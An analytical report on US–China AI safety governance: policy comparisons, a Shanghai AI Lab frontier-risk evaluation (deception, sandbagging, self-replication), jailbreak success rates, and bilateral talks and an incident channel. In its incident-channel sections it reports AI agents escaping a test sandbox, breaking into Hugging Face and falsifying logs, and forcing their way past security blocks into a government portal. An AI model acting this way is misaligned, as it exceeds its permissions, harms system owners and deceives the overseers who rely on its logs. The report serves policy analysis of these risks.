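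The researchers read the documents line by line in the original languages and labelled each relevant passage with the risk or type of governance it dealt with, using a list of labels adapted from one developed at CSET. This produced 430 passages, 241 Chinese and 189 American. Two of the researchers then independently rated the agreement on each topic and settled their differences by discussion. They called agreement strong if most or all of the material agreed, moderate if there were also important differences, and weak if the two countries mostly understood the subject differently.

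| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little information for users; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; consulting companies, experts and the public |
| Moderate | Failure in unusual conditions; bias; systems that are hard to explain; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Outside audits; registration or licensing; labels on AI content; evaluations; adversarial testing |
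| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure; limits on data or computing power; liability; trial schemes |

The two countries agreed most on ordinary product quality and only moderately on dangerous capabilities, the category closest to severe AI risk, where they used similar wording for different ideas. CAICT, the industry ministry's research institute, tested whether models would discuss hazardous chemicals, but it classed the subject as illegal content, together with gambling and pornography. Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required American officials to consider how much a model would add to what a weapon maker could already find on the internet.

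These approaches can produce different results for the same model. A model that refuses to name a poison would do well on a content test but might still help someone who asks, in innocent terms, why a laboratory procedure keeps failing.

American documents favoured outside audits of companies, whereas Chinese ones treated third-party testing as an option for companies that could not do it themselves. A 2024 version of a Chinese standard for generative AI mentioned chemical and biological weapons, but the drafters removed the reference from a later version. American texts mentioned self-replication and escape from human oversight much more often than Chinese ones.

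The study's weaknesses could bias its results in either direction. Using Concordia AI's report as a source probably favoured Chinese documents about safety. The researchers did not formally measure how consistently they applied their labels. Of the 189 American passages, 161 came from the executive branch, many of them from Biden's order, which Trump has since rescinded. The study also predates all three versions of China's safety framework, so it may understate how much Chinese officials now write about loss of control.

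### China's counterpart to the safety institutes

In 2024 Sheehan suggested that a stronger signal would be a Chinese body like the AI safety institutes that Britain and the United States had founded in 2023 to test advanced models. Beijing was rumoured to be considering one, but several parts of the state wanted to lead on AI governance and would have to agree.

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) began work in February 2025 and presents itself as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes in other countries. Its members include Tsinghua and Shanghai AI Lab. In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) credit Chinese AI experts with creating the association. They call its arrival a pivotal moment but expect it to face substantial challenges at home.

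*America and China Can Make AI Safer* (Knight and Singer, 2026) describes the association's people as connected to the government but outside it. This is useful to foreigners, who can meet specialists with some access to officials. But because these specialists are outside the government, the association's creation falls short of Sheehan's signal. A network of existing institutions does not show that the state has decided to test models for catastrophic risks.

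CnAISDA has given AI safety a more prominent platform. In July 2025 it hosted the World AI Conference's first plenary on the subject, where the head of a major state-affiliated think tank warned that people might misuse AI to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on the conference.

Two less visible changes may matter more because the bodies involved are closer to rulemaking. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that the standards committee TC260 has set up a working group on AI safety, and that a major state-backed testing institution has extended its benchmark to the risks of the most advanced models. Chinese regulators often use technical standards to turn general demands into specific requirements for companies.

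### What Shanghai AI Lab found

Testing models for risks is harder to fake than expressing concern, and the best public example of such testing comes from Shanghai AI Lab, a major state-backed research institution. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Shanghai AI Lab, 2025) reports tests of 18 models available by 10 July 2025. Eight came from the Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek, nine from the US companies Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and one from Mistral in France.

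The lab had written the underlying framework with Concordia AI. For each danger, its researchers consider where someone would deploy the model, who or what might cause harm, and which abilities would make the harm possible. They then set a red line, which marks an outcome that nobody should tolerate, and a yellow line, which gives early warning. *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024) sets out the idea of these lines and recommends basic tests for models below the yellow line and more rigorous safeguards for models above it. A model in the green zone can be used routinely with monitoring. One in the yellow zone needs stronger protection and controlled release. If a model reaches the red zone, its developer should suspend development or deployment.

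| Risk | What the testers examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Breaking into practice servers; finding a flaw and writing code to exploit it | All models green |
| Biological and chemical harm | Correcting laboratory procedures; hazardous knowledge; refusal of dangerous requests | Most models possibly yellow |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Changing the opinions of people or other models | Most models yellow |
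| Deception and scheming | Lying under pressure; deliberately doing badly on tests | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Uncontrolled AI research | Secretly pursuing a different goal during AI development | All models green |
| Self-replication | Setting up a working copy on another machine without supervision | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Collusion | Several AI agents committing fraud together | No zone assigned |

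No model crossed a red line, but the researchers found that newer models had gradually become less safe on cyberattacks, persuasion and collusion. They published this even though it reflected badly on Chinese products as well as American ones.

The lab could not rule out that most models belonged in the yellow zone for biological and chemical risks, and said that any stronger claim would need more detailed work. Knight and Singer overstate this tentative finding when they describe the lab as having "identified biological and chemical risks in most models".

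The evaluation shows that a Chinese state-backed institution shares many of American testers' concerns, including models that cheat on tests, and can test for them competently. Its researchers used Inspect, open-source testing software from Britain's safety institute, which should make future comparisons easier.

But the lab tested models that were already on the market, so its findings could not delay their release, and the developers did not have to respond. The reassuring result on cyberattacks is also out of date. In July 2026, Concordia AI launched a new version of its own platform for monitoring these risks, and its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, reported that multiple models had crossed a key threshold.

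### Rules that cost companies something

China regulates its AI companies heavily. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, calls China's AI regulations the most extensive and detailed in the world. Developers have to register and test many of their models, and regulators keep revising the requirements. Sheehan thinks the rules have not dramatically slowed innovation.

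China's early AI rules were meant to stop recommendation systems and chatbots from spreading politically sensitive material. Regulators later used the same tools to require labels on AI-generated content and to control companion chatbots, and they have begun to cover AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. Beijing therefore already has a system that could require tests for dangerous abilities, while Washington might have to create one.

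So far, Beijing has mostly not used the system for that purpose. In an interview cited in ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, Zhang Linghan, who directs an institute of AI governance at the China University of Political Science and Law, says that the rules for advanced AI do not require regular red-teaming and depend mainly on researchers behaving ethically and promptly reporting problems to the government. One national standard recommends, but does not require, adversarial testing of machine learning systems.

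Lawmakers have also been cautious. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* notes that they added a clause on AI to the Cybersecurity Law without creating new legal requirements. In August 2026, a Chinese foreign ministry official said the country was speeding up research into a broader AI law. Legal scholars have written several model laws, but the government has not adopted any of them.

Agents are the most promising exception. In May 2026 three agencies, including the internet regulator, named "operational loss of control" as a security risk and told developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents. China has also begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety, which Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, says would be the world's first. A binding standard could be costly if companies had to show, before selling an agent, that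 they can stop it. It could also just list good practices that companies already follow. Regulators have softened strict proposals before. When they completed their rules on AI companions, they relaxed several requirements while strengthening the protection of children, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*.

Officials may consider other dangers more urgent. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a major state-affiliated think tank accepted that human-level AI might escape control but gave the problem medium-to-low priority because it considered this unlikely to happen soon. Many American officials would probably share this view. It would explain why Chinese documents on loss of control have multiplied but few requirements have accompanied them.

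### What Chinese developers do in practice

Knight and Singer cite American government tests in which R1-0528, an open model from DeepSeek, accepted malicious instructions 12 times as often as leading US models. Standard jailbreaking methods got harmful answers from DeepSeek's models 94% of the time, compared with 8% for similar American models. Tech Policy Press reports that Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, also refused requests about biological weapons less reliably than US models.

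The US government has an interest in making Chinese products look dangerous, but Chinese testers have reported problems too. The think tank that ranked loss of control fairly low found that most of the coding models it tested lacked adequate safeguards against use in cyberattacks.

These results are good evidence that Beijing has not made its companies protect their models against determined misuse. Regulators checked for politically sensitive answers, so the companies had more reason to learn how to block those than to spend money on stopping a would-be terrorist.

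In August 2026 Moonshot's newer Kimi K3 got around the restrictions of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute. OpenAI's agents had done something worse the month before, so the incident is better evidence of a problem with current AI than of a difference between the two countries.

Some Chinese developers now talk more openly about the risks. Xiao mentions Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek and Tang Jie, a co-founder of Zhipu (now Z.ai), who have both discussed human-level AI in public and stressed safety evaluation. The quality of the safeguards in either company's next model will be better evidence of how seriously they take the risks than these remarks are.

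### Beijing's answer to calls for a slowdown

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Elon Musk agreed. Two days later a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, replied that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance (Xinhua, *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance*, 2026).

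The Chinese government dismissed a warning about dangers its own experts describe, but this is probably weaker evidence for the sceptics than it looks. Amodei had also said that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger to the world, and he wanted Washington to keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China. Business Standard's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) treats Guo's remarks mainly as an answer to that part of the essay. Chinese state media took the same line. The *China Daily* called the American executives' plan a "coordinated play" to preserve US dominance, according to CNA's version of the Reuters report.

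Beijing's refusal supports McGuire's view that China will not accept second place, but it reveals little about how Chinese leaders judge the danger, because a government could reject a slowdown that left it permanently behind whether it feared AI greatly or not at all. An offer to slow both countries equally would be a better test. Trump also played down the calls for a slowdown, on the grounds that "whoever wins AI, wins".

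Guo took a different tone the next day, when a reporter asked how China assessed the risks. According to Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026), he said China took them seriously and wanted stronger safeguards against loss of control. He cited the new safety framework, which the authorities had released on the day of his "fear-mongering" remark. He also said no country or company could solve the problem alone. The two answers are consistent if Beijing accepts that AI is dangerous but refuses to let American companies decide what to do about it.

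Tse thinks Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks but differ in how they frame and rank them. Chinese policymakers generally see AI as a powerful technology that the state can control with standards and supervision. If they are wrong, they could take the risks seriously and still do too little.

### What changed specialists' assessments, and what would settle the question

For most of the five years before 2024, Sheehan thought it unclear whether Chinese scientists or policymakers shared Western fears of extreme risks. The growing number of research papers, the warnings from senior scientists and the plenum's clause on AI safety persuaded him that many did. *How China Thinks About AI Safety* (Colville, 2024), an interview with Sheehan from the following month, suggested in its introduction that official attitudes might be at a turning point.

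By April 2026, Knight and Singer could cite newer evidence, the 2025 safety framework and the Shanghai evaluation, as signs that Beijing was starting to take "meaningful steps", but they still found talk about AI risks more common than concrete policy. Thorbecke went further in September, writing that China no longer needed convincing that the risks were serious, but that its officials had to believe safety was not a pretext for holding their country back.

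Sheehan remains more cautious about what officials say. In July 2026 he wrote that Americans can't take a Chinese official's word that Beijing is testing for a given danger. He thinks a long technical conversation often reveals whether the other side has seriously worked on the problem, but doesn't guarantee that it will act. If Chinese officials offered safety measures only in return for looser chip controls, he thinks Washington should walk away, because a government that treats safety as a concession will not do it well. Xiao argued in *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* (2026) that China has repeatedly shown that it is open to such conversations, but conceded in September that Beijing had not publicly set out a clear agenda for the new talks.

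The most convincing action would be for Beijing to stop a leading Chinese company from releasing a valuable model because it had failed a test for a catastrophic danger. Suppose Moonshot built a model as capable as the best American ones, and testers found that it could guide an amateur through making a pathogen. Chinese companies usually let anyone download their models, and nobody can recall a model once it has been downloaded. If regulators ordered Moonshot to keep this one private until it was safer, China would be giving up sales, prestige and perhaps some ground to the United States.

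Smaller steps would also be evidence that Beijing takes severe risks seriously. For example, regulators could require tests like Shanghai AI Lab's before release, a possibility Sheehan raised in 2024. An early sign will be whether the mandatory standard for agents includes such tests and penalties for failing them.

The absence of such rules does not prove indifference. While Chinese models were well behind American ones, officials could reasonably wait for more dangerous systems to appear before restricting developers. That justification is weaker now that the gap has narrowed. Xiao describes the shock in Silicon Valley at how close Kimi K3 came to the best US models. Americans should apply the same standard to their own government, since Trump rescinded the order requiring US developers to report their largest training runs to the government.

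Even a strict rule might not last. Singer and Sheehan (2025) find in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* that Chinese policy has alternated between control and growth since 2017, as leaders' confidence in the country's technology and economy has changed. A requirement that survived a period when leaders thought China was falling behind would be much stronger evidence that Beijing takes severe risks seriously than one adopted when they felt secure.

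Outsiders would also have to know why regulators had acted. If regulators blocked a model without explanation, foreign analysts could easily assume that they were censoring its output about Xi.

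## What official talks have produced since 2023

Official talks are further evidence of how willing each government is to cooperate. Since 2023, their leaders have reached some kind of understanding on AI at five summits. Their officials are publicly known to have held only one separate meeting on AI, in Geneva in May 2024.

| Meeting | What the two sides agreed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Woodside, November 2023 | To hold government talks on AI | The Geneva meeting, six months later |
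| Geneva, May 2024 | Nothing jointly; they exchanged views | No second session |
| Lima, November 2024 | That humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons | No known work on carrying it out |
| Beijing, May 2026 | To hold government talks on AI | Discussions alongside trade talks in September |
| Washington, September 2026 | A regular dialogue and a channel for AI incidents | Conflicting accounts of whether the channel works |
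| Shenzhen, November 2026 | By the American account, human involvement in major military decisions, and "joint guardrails" | No published text by late November |

### Woodside and the work before it

In September 2023, before the leaders met, sources quoted in the South China Morning Post's *China and US set up finance and economic discussion channels* said that the two sides were already working on dialogues about arms control and AI. They had made little progress on restoring contacts between their armed forces, which Beijing had cut back after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. Beijing seems to have found it easier to start discussing AI than to restore military contacts.

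Biden and Xi met in Woodside, California, on 15 November 2023. Press reports beforehand had suggested that they might promise to keep AI out of autonomous weapons and the control of nuclear warheads, but they agreed only to talks. The White House said that the leaders had affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI and improve its safety through government talks. Beijing announced an intergovernmental dialogue on AI but did not state that purpose. Chinese officials could therefore raise other subjects at the first meeting, including their complaints about American technology policy, without departing from what Beijing had announced.

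American specialists saw the agreement as an opening that still needed an agenda. Webster and Hass tried to supply one two months later.

Participants in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue had already discussed some of these topics. By the end of 2020 Fu Ying, who led the Chinese side, and John Allen of Brookings were writing together about which uses of AI-enabled weapons should be off limits. The two governments took up part of that subject in Lima four years later. The dialogue's 2026 essays covered misuse of AI by terrorists and criminals, which was also a topic that American officials planned for the Beijing summit.

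The order of events is consistent with the scholars having helped prepare for the official talks, but also with both groups having responded to the same news. The stronger argument for the dialogue is that its American and Chinese members were still publishing together in 2026, after two years without AI talks between their governments. Officials who wanted to resume talks could therefore consult people who already knew each other's positions.

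### Who went to Geneva, and what for

In January 2024 Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, and Wang Yi, China's foreign minister, agreed to hold the first session of official talks on AI that spring. It took place on 14 May.

Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department, both responsible for technology, led the American delegation. Yang Tao, who headed the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese delegation. Americans have often complained that Beijing sent people who worked on relations with the United States rather than on technology.

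The complaint is fair about the Chinese delegation's leadership but less fair about the delegation as a whole. The Chinese foreign ministry said that the science and industry ministries, the main economic planning agency and the internet regulator all sent officials. Some of these bodies write China's AI rules. Outsiders don't know how freely their officials could speak with a diplomat in charge. Officials who know how to regulate chatbots may also know little about testing a model for dangerous abilities.

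The two sides also had different aims. American officials said before the meeting that they did not expect a joint statement and would not negotiate over their technology restrictions. Afterwards, the White House said the Americans had explained their approach to AI safety and raised concerns about misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese foreign ministry said its officials had taken a stern position on the American restrictions and argued for the United Nations as the main channel for governing AI.

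In a report carried in 水母网's *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026), the state broadcaster CCTV later gave a milder account, saying only that the two sides had discussed AI's risks and global governance. By then Beijing was promoting a new dialogue and had little reason to bring up how the first had gone.

The first meeting was full of complaints, but it could still have been useful if another had followed. When Sullivan visited Beijing in August 2024, China listed a second round of AI talks among the meetings the two governments were planning. No second round took place before Biden left office. Gewirtz later explained that Beijing had concluded there was little downside to discussing AI safety, which is consistent with its willingness to attend the first round and its lack of urgency about a second.

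### Lima

Biden and Xi reached their most specific agreement on AI at their last meeting, in Lima on 16 November 2024. They affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", in the White House's words. They also said their countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* reported that an official Chinese summary echoed the point about nuclear weapons.

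Of the AI agreements since 2023 that concern what either country may do, this is the only one that both governments clearly described in the same way. Beijing has also continued to affirm it since the American presidency changed hands, and the state broadcaster CCTV repeated both parts in almost the same terms in October 2026.

The subject was new for official talks. The Geneva meeting was not believed to have covered nuclear decisions, according to Asia Financial, and Washington had spent months trying to overcome Beijing's resistance to any nuclear talks. Officials had met once on nuclear arms control, in November 2023, and Beijing suspended those talks the following July over American arms sales to Taiwan. A joint sentence about nuclear weapons was therefore some progress, but it placed no limit on China's arsenal, which the Pentagon estimated at 500 operational warheads and expected to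 pass 1,000 by 2030.

Sheehan had judged such a commitment a small sacrifice with symbolic value, and this still seems right. Neither government is known to have wanted a machine to decide on a nuclear launch, so neither had to change its plans. The statement also doesn't cover the steps before the decision. If an AI system wrongly reported incoming missiles and a president had ten minutes to respond, a human would still make the decision, but it would be based on the system's mistake.

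Asia Financial noted at the time that it was unclear whether the statement would lead to further talks or action. In 2026, Stokes and Remler were still asking for experts to work out how to implement it.

### The gap in 2025

Trump returned to office two months after the Lima meeting, and the two governments held no AI dialogue in his first year back. He and Xi met in South Korea in October 2025 and dealt mainly with trade. In its account of the meeting, China named AI as one of several fields with good prospects for cooperation.

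Nobody announced an end to the AI talks, whereas Beijing had publicly suspended dialogues in 2022. The AI talks had already gone eight months without a second session when Biden left office, and the new administration had not said whether it wanted them. This looks more like neglect than retaliation, and it supports Asia Society's argument that talks can fail because no office in either capital is clearly responsible for them.

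Neglect is easier to fix than deliberate refusal. An office required to hold regular meetings might have kept the Geneva talks going, whereas a leader angry about Taiwan may refuse to send a delegation whatever his officials advise. But the gap also suggests that neither government saw much need for the talks.

### Beijing, May 2026

Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. According to CCTV, he and Xi had a constructive exchange about AI and agreed to hold an intergovernmental dialogue. Biden and Xi had also agreed to such a dialogue at Woodside in November 2023.

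Specialists expected little from it. McGuire thought China was too far behind to accept limits, and Sheehan doubted that the two sides would answer a hotline promptly. Four months later the leaders agreed to create an incident channel. No one outside the two governments has yet seen either of them try to use it, so Sheehan could still be right.

### The Washington texts compared

The September agreement came out of trade talks. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), published three days before Xi's state dinner at the White House, described "candid, in-depth and constructive exchanges" during economic and trade consultations. At that weekend's meetings, Treasury Secretary Bessent concentrated on setting up the incident channel, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

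In 2024 the National Security Council and the State Department ran the American side. Putting Bessent in charge makes AI less likely to be forgotten, since trade officials meet often. But it also makes it harder to keep export controls in the economic channels and out of the safety talks, as Kimmel wants, because the same American official deals with both.

The White House published its account late on 25 September in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The table compares the fact sheet's terms, as Berkowitz reported them, with those that Chinese state media gave.

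| Point | White House | Chinese state media |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.–China Super Intelligence Dialogue | China–US Artificial Intelligence Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of "SI" | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next meeting | By November | In November |
| Incidents | A bilateral communication channel | A communication channel |
| Preferred term | Both sides agreed to say "super intelligence" | "Artificial intelligence" throughout |

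The first four rows match so closely that officials probably negotiated the wording. After Woodside, the two governments had described the purpose of the talks differently. Both now also had a deadline for meeting, which neither had announced in 2023.

The difference over what to call AI is trivial, but it is a reason to be careful with American accounts of what China has agreed to. The White House said that both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) and The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). On 29 September Trump ordered the US government to adopt the term. CCTV covered the order as an American curiosity and kept using "artificial intelligence". After Shenzhen, Trump told reporters that Xi liked the term too, but Xinhua's report of what Xi said there did not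 include it.

The two sides also seem to want different things from the dialogue. 千龙网's *共促全球人工智能健康有序发展* (2026), a republished commentary from the state news site China Economic Net, expresses hope that the dialogue will lead to joint research, better risk assessment and global rules. It also criticises technology and trade barriers, which it says raise the cost of innovation everywhere. Bessent described narrower aims to the National Committee on US–China Relations on 10 November. He said the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

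A Chinese diplomat could therefore raise chip restrictions in the new dialogue as a barrier to realising AI's benefits, and claim that the agreed wording covers them. The dialogue could then go wrong in much the same way as the Geneva talks did.

Reactions varied with what people had hoped for. The Chinese foreign ministry called the dialogue an "important pathway" (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI*, 2026). CCTV described the move from an agreement in principle to a regular channel as an important breakthrough. McGuire doubted that the relationship allowed much more. Melanie Sisson, a Brookings specialist on military technology, told VOA that even a modest agreement in November could be a foundation for later cooperation, though she did not expect a breakthrough.

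### Whether the incident channel exists yet

Kevin Rudd, the global head of Asia Society and a former Australian prime minister, told CCTV in the report of 5 October, ten days after the agreement, that he understood the channel to be already running. On 10 November Bessent said only that the two sides had agreed to establish a direct channel, and he did not say later that month whether it was working. Rudd is well connected in both capitals, but Bessent negotiated the agreement and would probably have announced the channel if it were working, so its existence remains doubtful.

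American and Chinese commentators have both compared the channel to the "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow, which actually carried written messages. 水母网 carried CCTV's short history of that line. American and Soviet representatives signed a memorandum in Geneva in June 1963, and the line opened that August. The public memorandum specified the equipment, the cable routes and each side's duty to deliver messages promptly to its head of government. Washington and Beijing have published no comparable document. Berkowitz noted that it was unclear what kind of incident would justify using the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other.

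### What would trigger a warning

Three specialists told VOA what they thought the channel should cover. Triolo, who advises companies on China and technology, suggested that a likely trigger would be an autonomous AI agent getting into websites or other internet resources in either country without permission. Chan expected the governments to concentrate on incidents that do grave damage to people or the economy, such as an AI system accidentally attacking a hospital's computers and forcing it to close. Sisson distinguished accidents or unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. If an incident affected nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure, she wanted both leaders to be told quickly.

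These proposals would apply differently to an incident that has already happened. In July 2026, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide what they were doing. Triolo's trigger would cover this because Hugging Face is an American company. It would also count as an accident under Sisson's proposal. It might not qualify under Chan's standard, since the agents didn't shut down anything comparable to a hospital. Beijing would still have had good reason to want a warning, because Chinese developers publish many of their models on the site.

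In June an OpenAI agent entered an Australian government health data portal. According to CCTV, after security measures blocked the agent, it found its own way in, took internal files and tried to write to the server. Triolo's trigger for notification, read literally, would not cover this incident because the portal was in neither China nor the United States. But an agent that has broken into one government's systems could break into another's, so a notification rule based on where the damage occurred would miss some of the most useful warnings.

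CCTV also relayed a CNN report that US forces had prepared to board a merchant ship after an American intelligence analyst used a chatbot that wrongly identified its cargo as nuclear material. The boarding did not go ahead after an officer rechecked the analyst's report and found that AI had helped to write it. Nobody was hurt, so Chan's standard would not require a warning. If the ship had been Chinese, the error could have led to the kind of misunderstanding that a channel is supposed to prevent, but few armed forces would willingly tell a rival about such an embarrassing mistake.

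The governments therefore have to choose how serious a failure must be before they report it. If the threshold is low, each will have to report failures that reveal how its systems work and where they are weak. If it is high, the channel may carry nothing for years, and the first real message will go to people who have never used it. The operators of the Moscow–Washington line dealt with that problem by sending each other regular test messages. Washington and Beijing could do the same and keep the threshold fairly high.

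Triolo pointed out that neither government can pass on a warning it has not received. Each would first need rules requiring its large AI companies to report serious incidents to it. The two governments would then have to agree on which reports to share. He thought they would probably need technical staff for this, either in existing AI safety institutions or in new regulators.

China is closer to having such rules, since its AI regulations already require some incident reporting. In the United States, California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to a state emergency office, which does not handle diplomacy with China. A national rule would solve that problem, but it would not help when a company does not know what its own systems have done. OpenAI says it discovered only on 20 July that its agents had probably carried out the 11–13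 July attack on Hugging Face. A Chinese official who asked on 15 July about the attack could have received an honest answer that left out the agents' probable role.

Triolo thought a channel could stay useful even when relations were tense, if both sides protected the sensitive information passing through it. Companies would care about this too, because OpenAI, for example, would have a strong reason to report as little as the law allowed if it expected a description of its security failures to reach Chinese intelligence.

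### Two accounts of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. Publicly, Trump warned that AI regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). VOA reported that Trump told the summit the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", but added that AI had some bad elements and needed watching.

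The next day, back in Washington, he announced the "joint guardrails". He had said in September he was reluctant to add any because he wanted to preserve America's lead. He described them as something he and Xi would do, "the two of us", and did not mention the dialogue their governments had created two months before.

Bessent made the more specific claim. He told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. But in the same interview he referred to "major military actions" and a "major military operation". A rule covering all military decisions would change how both countries operate, because armed forces make thousands of decisions a day that software could influence, from routing supplies to identifying targets. If the rule covered only major operations, it would change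 little, because commanders already approve those.

Beijing had not publicly confirmed either version when the main reports on the summit appeared. In Xinhua's account, carried by Global Times (2026), Xi called on both countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. The account does not mention military decisions. At the end of November, neither side had explained how the understanding would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

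Bessent may have treated Xi's general remark about human control as agreement to a more specific American point. Or Xi may have agreed in private but preferred not to publish a limit on his own armed forces. The public record does not settle which is right. The leaders did put security commitments in writing that day. With Putin, they declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and agreed to talk about reducing nuclear risks, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). They could also have put an agreement on military AI in writing if both governments had considered it firm.

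For now it is safest to treat the claim as Bessent's description of a conversation. Beijing endorsed the Lima statement that Biden's White House published in 2024, but it has not confirmed this claim. If it did, the new understanding would reach much further than the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons.

Even a confirmed promise would leave the meaning of "involved" unclear. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that China's military wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act before its adversaries do. Without clear limits on which decisions must stay with people, he thought commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations. In the merchant ship case, for example, a human analyst was involved from the start and passed on the chatbot's mistake, and the boarding went no further only because a second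 person checked. Liao wants the governments to work through concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or escalate a war, which he says are still lacking.

Chinese academics reacted cautiously. Cui Fan, a trade specialist at the University of International Business and Economics in Beijing, thought Washington wanted the two countries to manage the risks jointly while the United States kept its technological advantage. Bessent's interview supports this view. He said the military understanding had nothing to do with competition, but also that American companies had to stay ahead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Wu Xinbo of Fudan University in Shanghai told Global Times that officials now had to carry out what the leaders had agreed at their earlier meetings.

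### The exchange due by November

The dialogue's next session was supposed to take place at the Shenzhen summit. Bessent said beforehand that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in charge of decisions. Experts told VOA that even an initial exchange about recent incidents, safety practices and each side's view of the risks would show that both governments were serious.

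It is unclear whether even this happened. Xinhua's account covers what Xi and Trump told each other, and Bessent's interview afterwards covers what the leaders agreed. Neither mentions officials holding a session of the AI dialogue. KJZZ described the results of the whole trip as mostly agreements to continue discussions. Officials may have met without publicity, as technical staff often do around a summit, so the lack of an announcement does not prove that they missed their deadline. But both governments had announced the deadline and had reasons to advertise keeping it. As of the end of November, the exchange is unconfirmed, and it is somewhat more likely than not to have been delayed or reduced to a few minutes of the leaders' conversation.

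### Progress, repetition and the two leaders

Official talks have made some progress since 2023. The two governments first agreed to talk, then agreed on a sentence about nuclear weapons, and now plan to set up a channel for warnings. They now describe the purpose of their dialogue in almost the same words. Bessent's proposed agenda of testing methods and incident alerts is much closer to what specialists such as Sheehan and Chan recommended than anything the White House announced after Woodside.

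Official talks since 2023 have produced mostly promises. The US and Chinese leaders agreed to an AI dialogue in November 2023 and again in May and September 2026, but the only session known to have taken place was in Geneva. There is no public evidence that either government has changed how it tests, builds or uses AI systems because of these talks.

The talks have also depended heavily on the leaders. Every agreement in the table came from a summit, and the trade teams discussed AI in September because Xi was about to arrive in Washington. Geneva, the only meeting that officials held without a summit close by, produced no agreement, perhaps because officials had little authority to make one without their leaders present.

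Leaders can move quickly when they want to. Trump went from reluctance to joint guardrails in two months. KJZZ reported that growing technology outages had led him to replace the White House's cyber director around that time. He could reverse his position just as quickly, and there is so far no sign of an institution that would keep the talks going if he did. The sceptics' main example is Beijing's suspension of dialogues over Taiwan in 2022. Nothing similar has yet happened in the AI talks, partly because there were no talks for most of this period.

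Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. The agenda is already full, since Reuters expects the meeting to settle tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods and the future of the two countries' tariff truce. Bessent said he was approaching it with "a very realistic point of view". At the meeting, the leaders could publish the understanding on military AI or say what the guardrails are. A working session on AI in early 2027, with no summit to prepare for, would be better evidence that the dialogue can continue without leaders' meetings.

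## Do chip export controls prevent cooperation or make it possible?

Washington has restricted China's access to advanced AI chips throughout the official talks. Some specialists think these export controls have made Beijing distrust any American proposal on AI safety. Others think that Beijing talks because it is behind, and that the controls help keep it behind.

### What changed in October 2022

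On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring licences to sell China the most powerful AI chips or the equipment for making advanced chips. It wanted to keep China from acquiring technology that could help modernise its armed forces, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023). The rules covered chips that exceeded two thresholds, one for how fast a chip calculates and one for how fast it exchanges data with other chips. The second threshold mattered because developers train large models on thousands of chips working together.

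Earlier controls had mostly singled out particular customers, such as Huawei, or military uses, but the new ones applied to all of China. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, had explained the change of aim in a speech three weeks earlier. He said the United States had long been content to stay a couple of generations ahead in important technologies, but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips.

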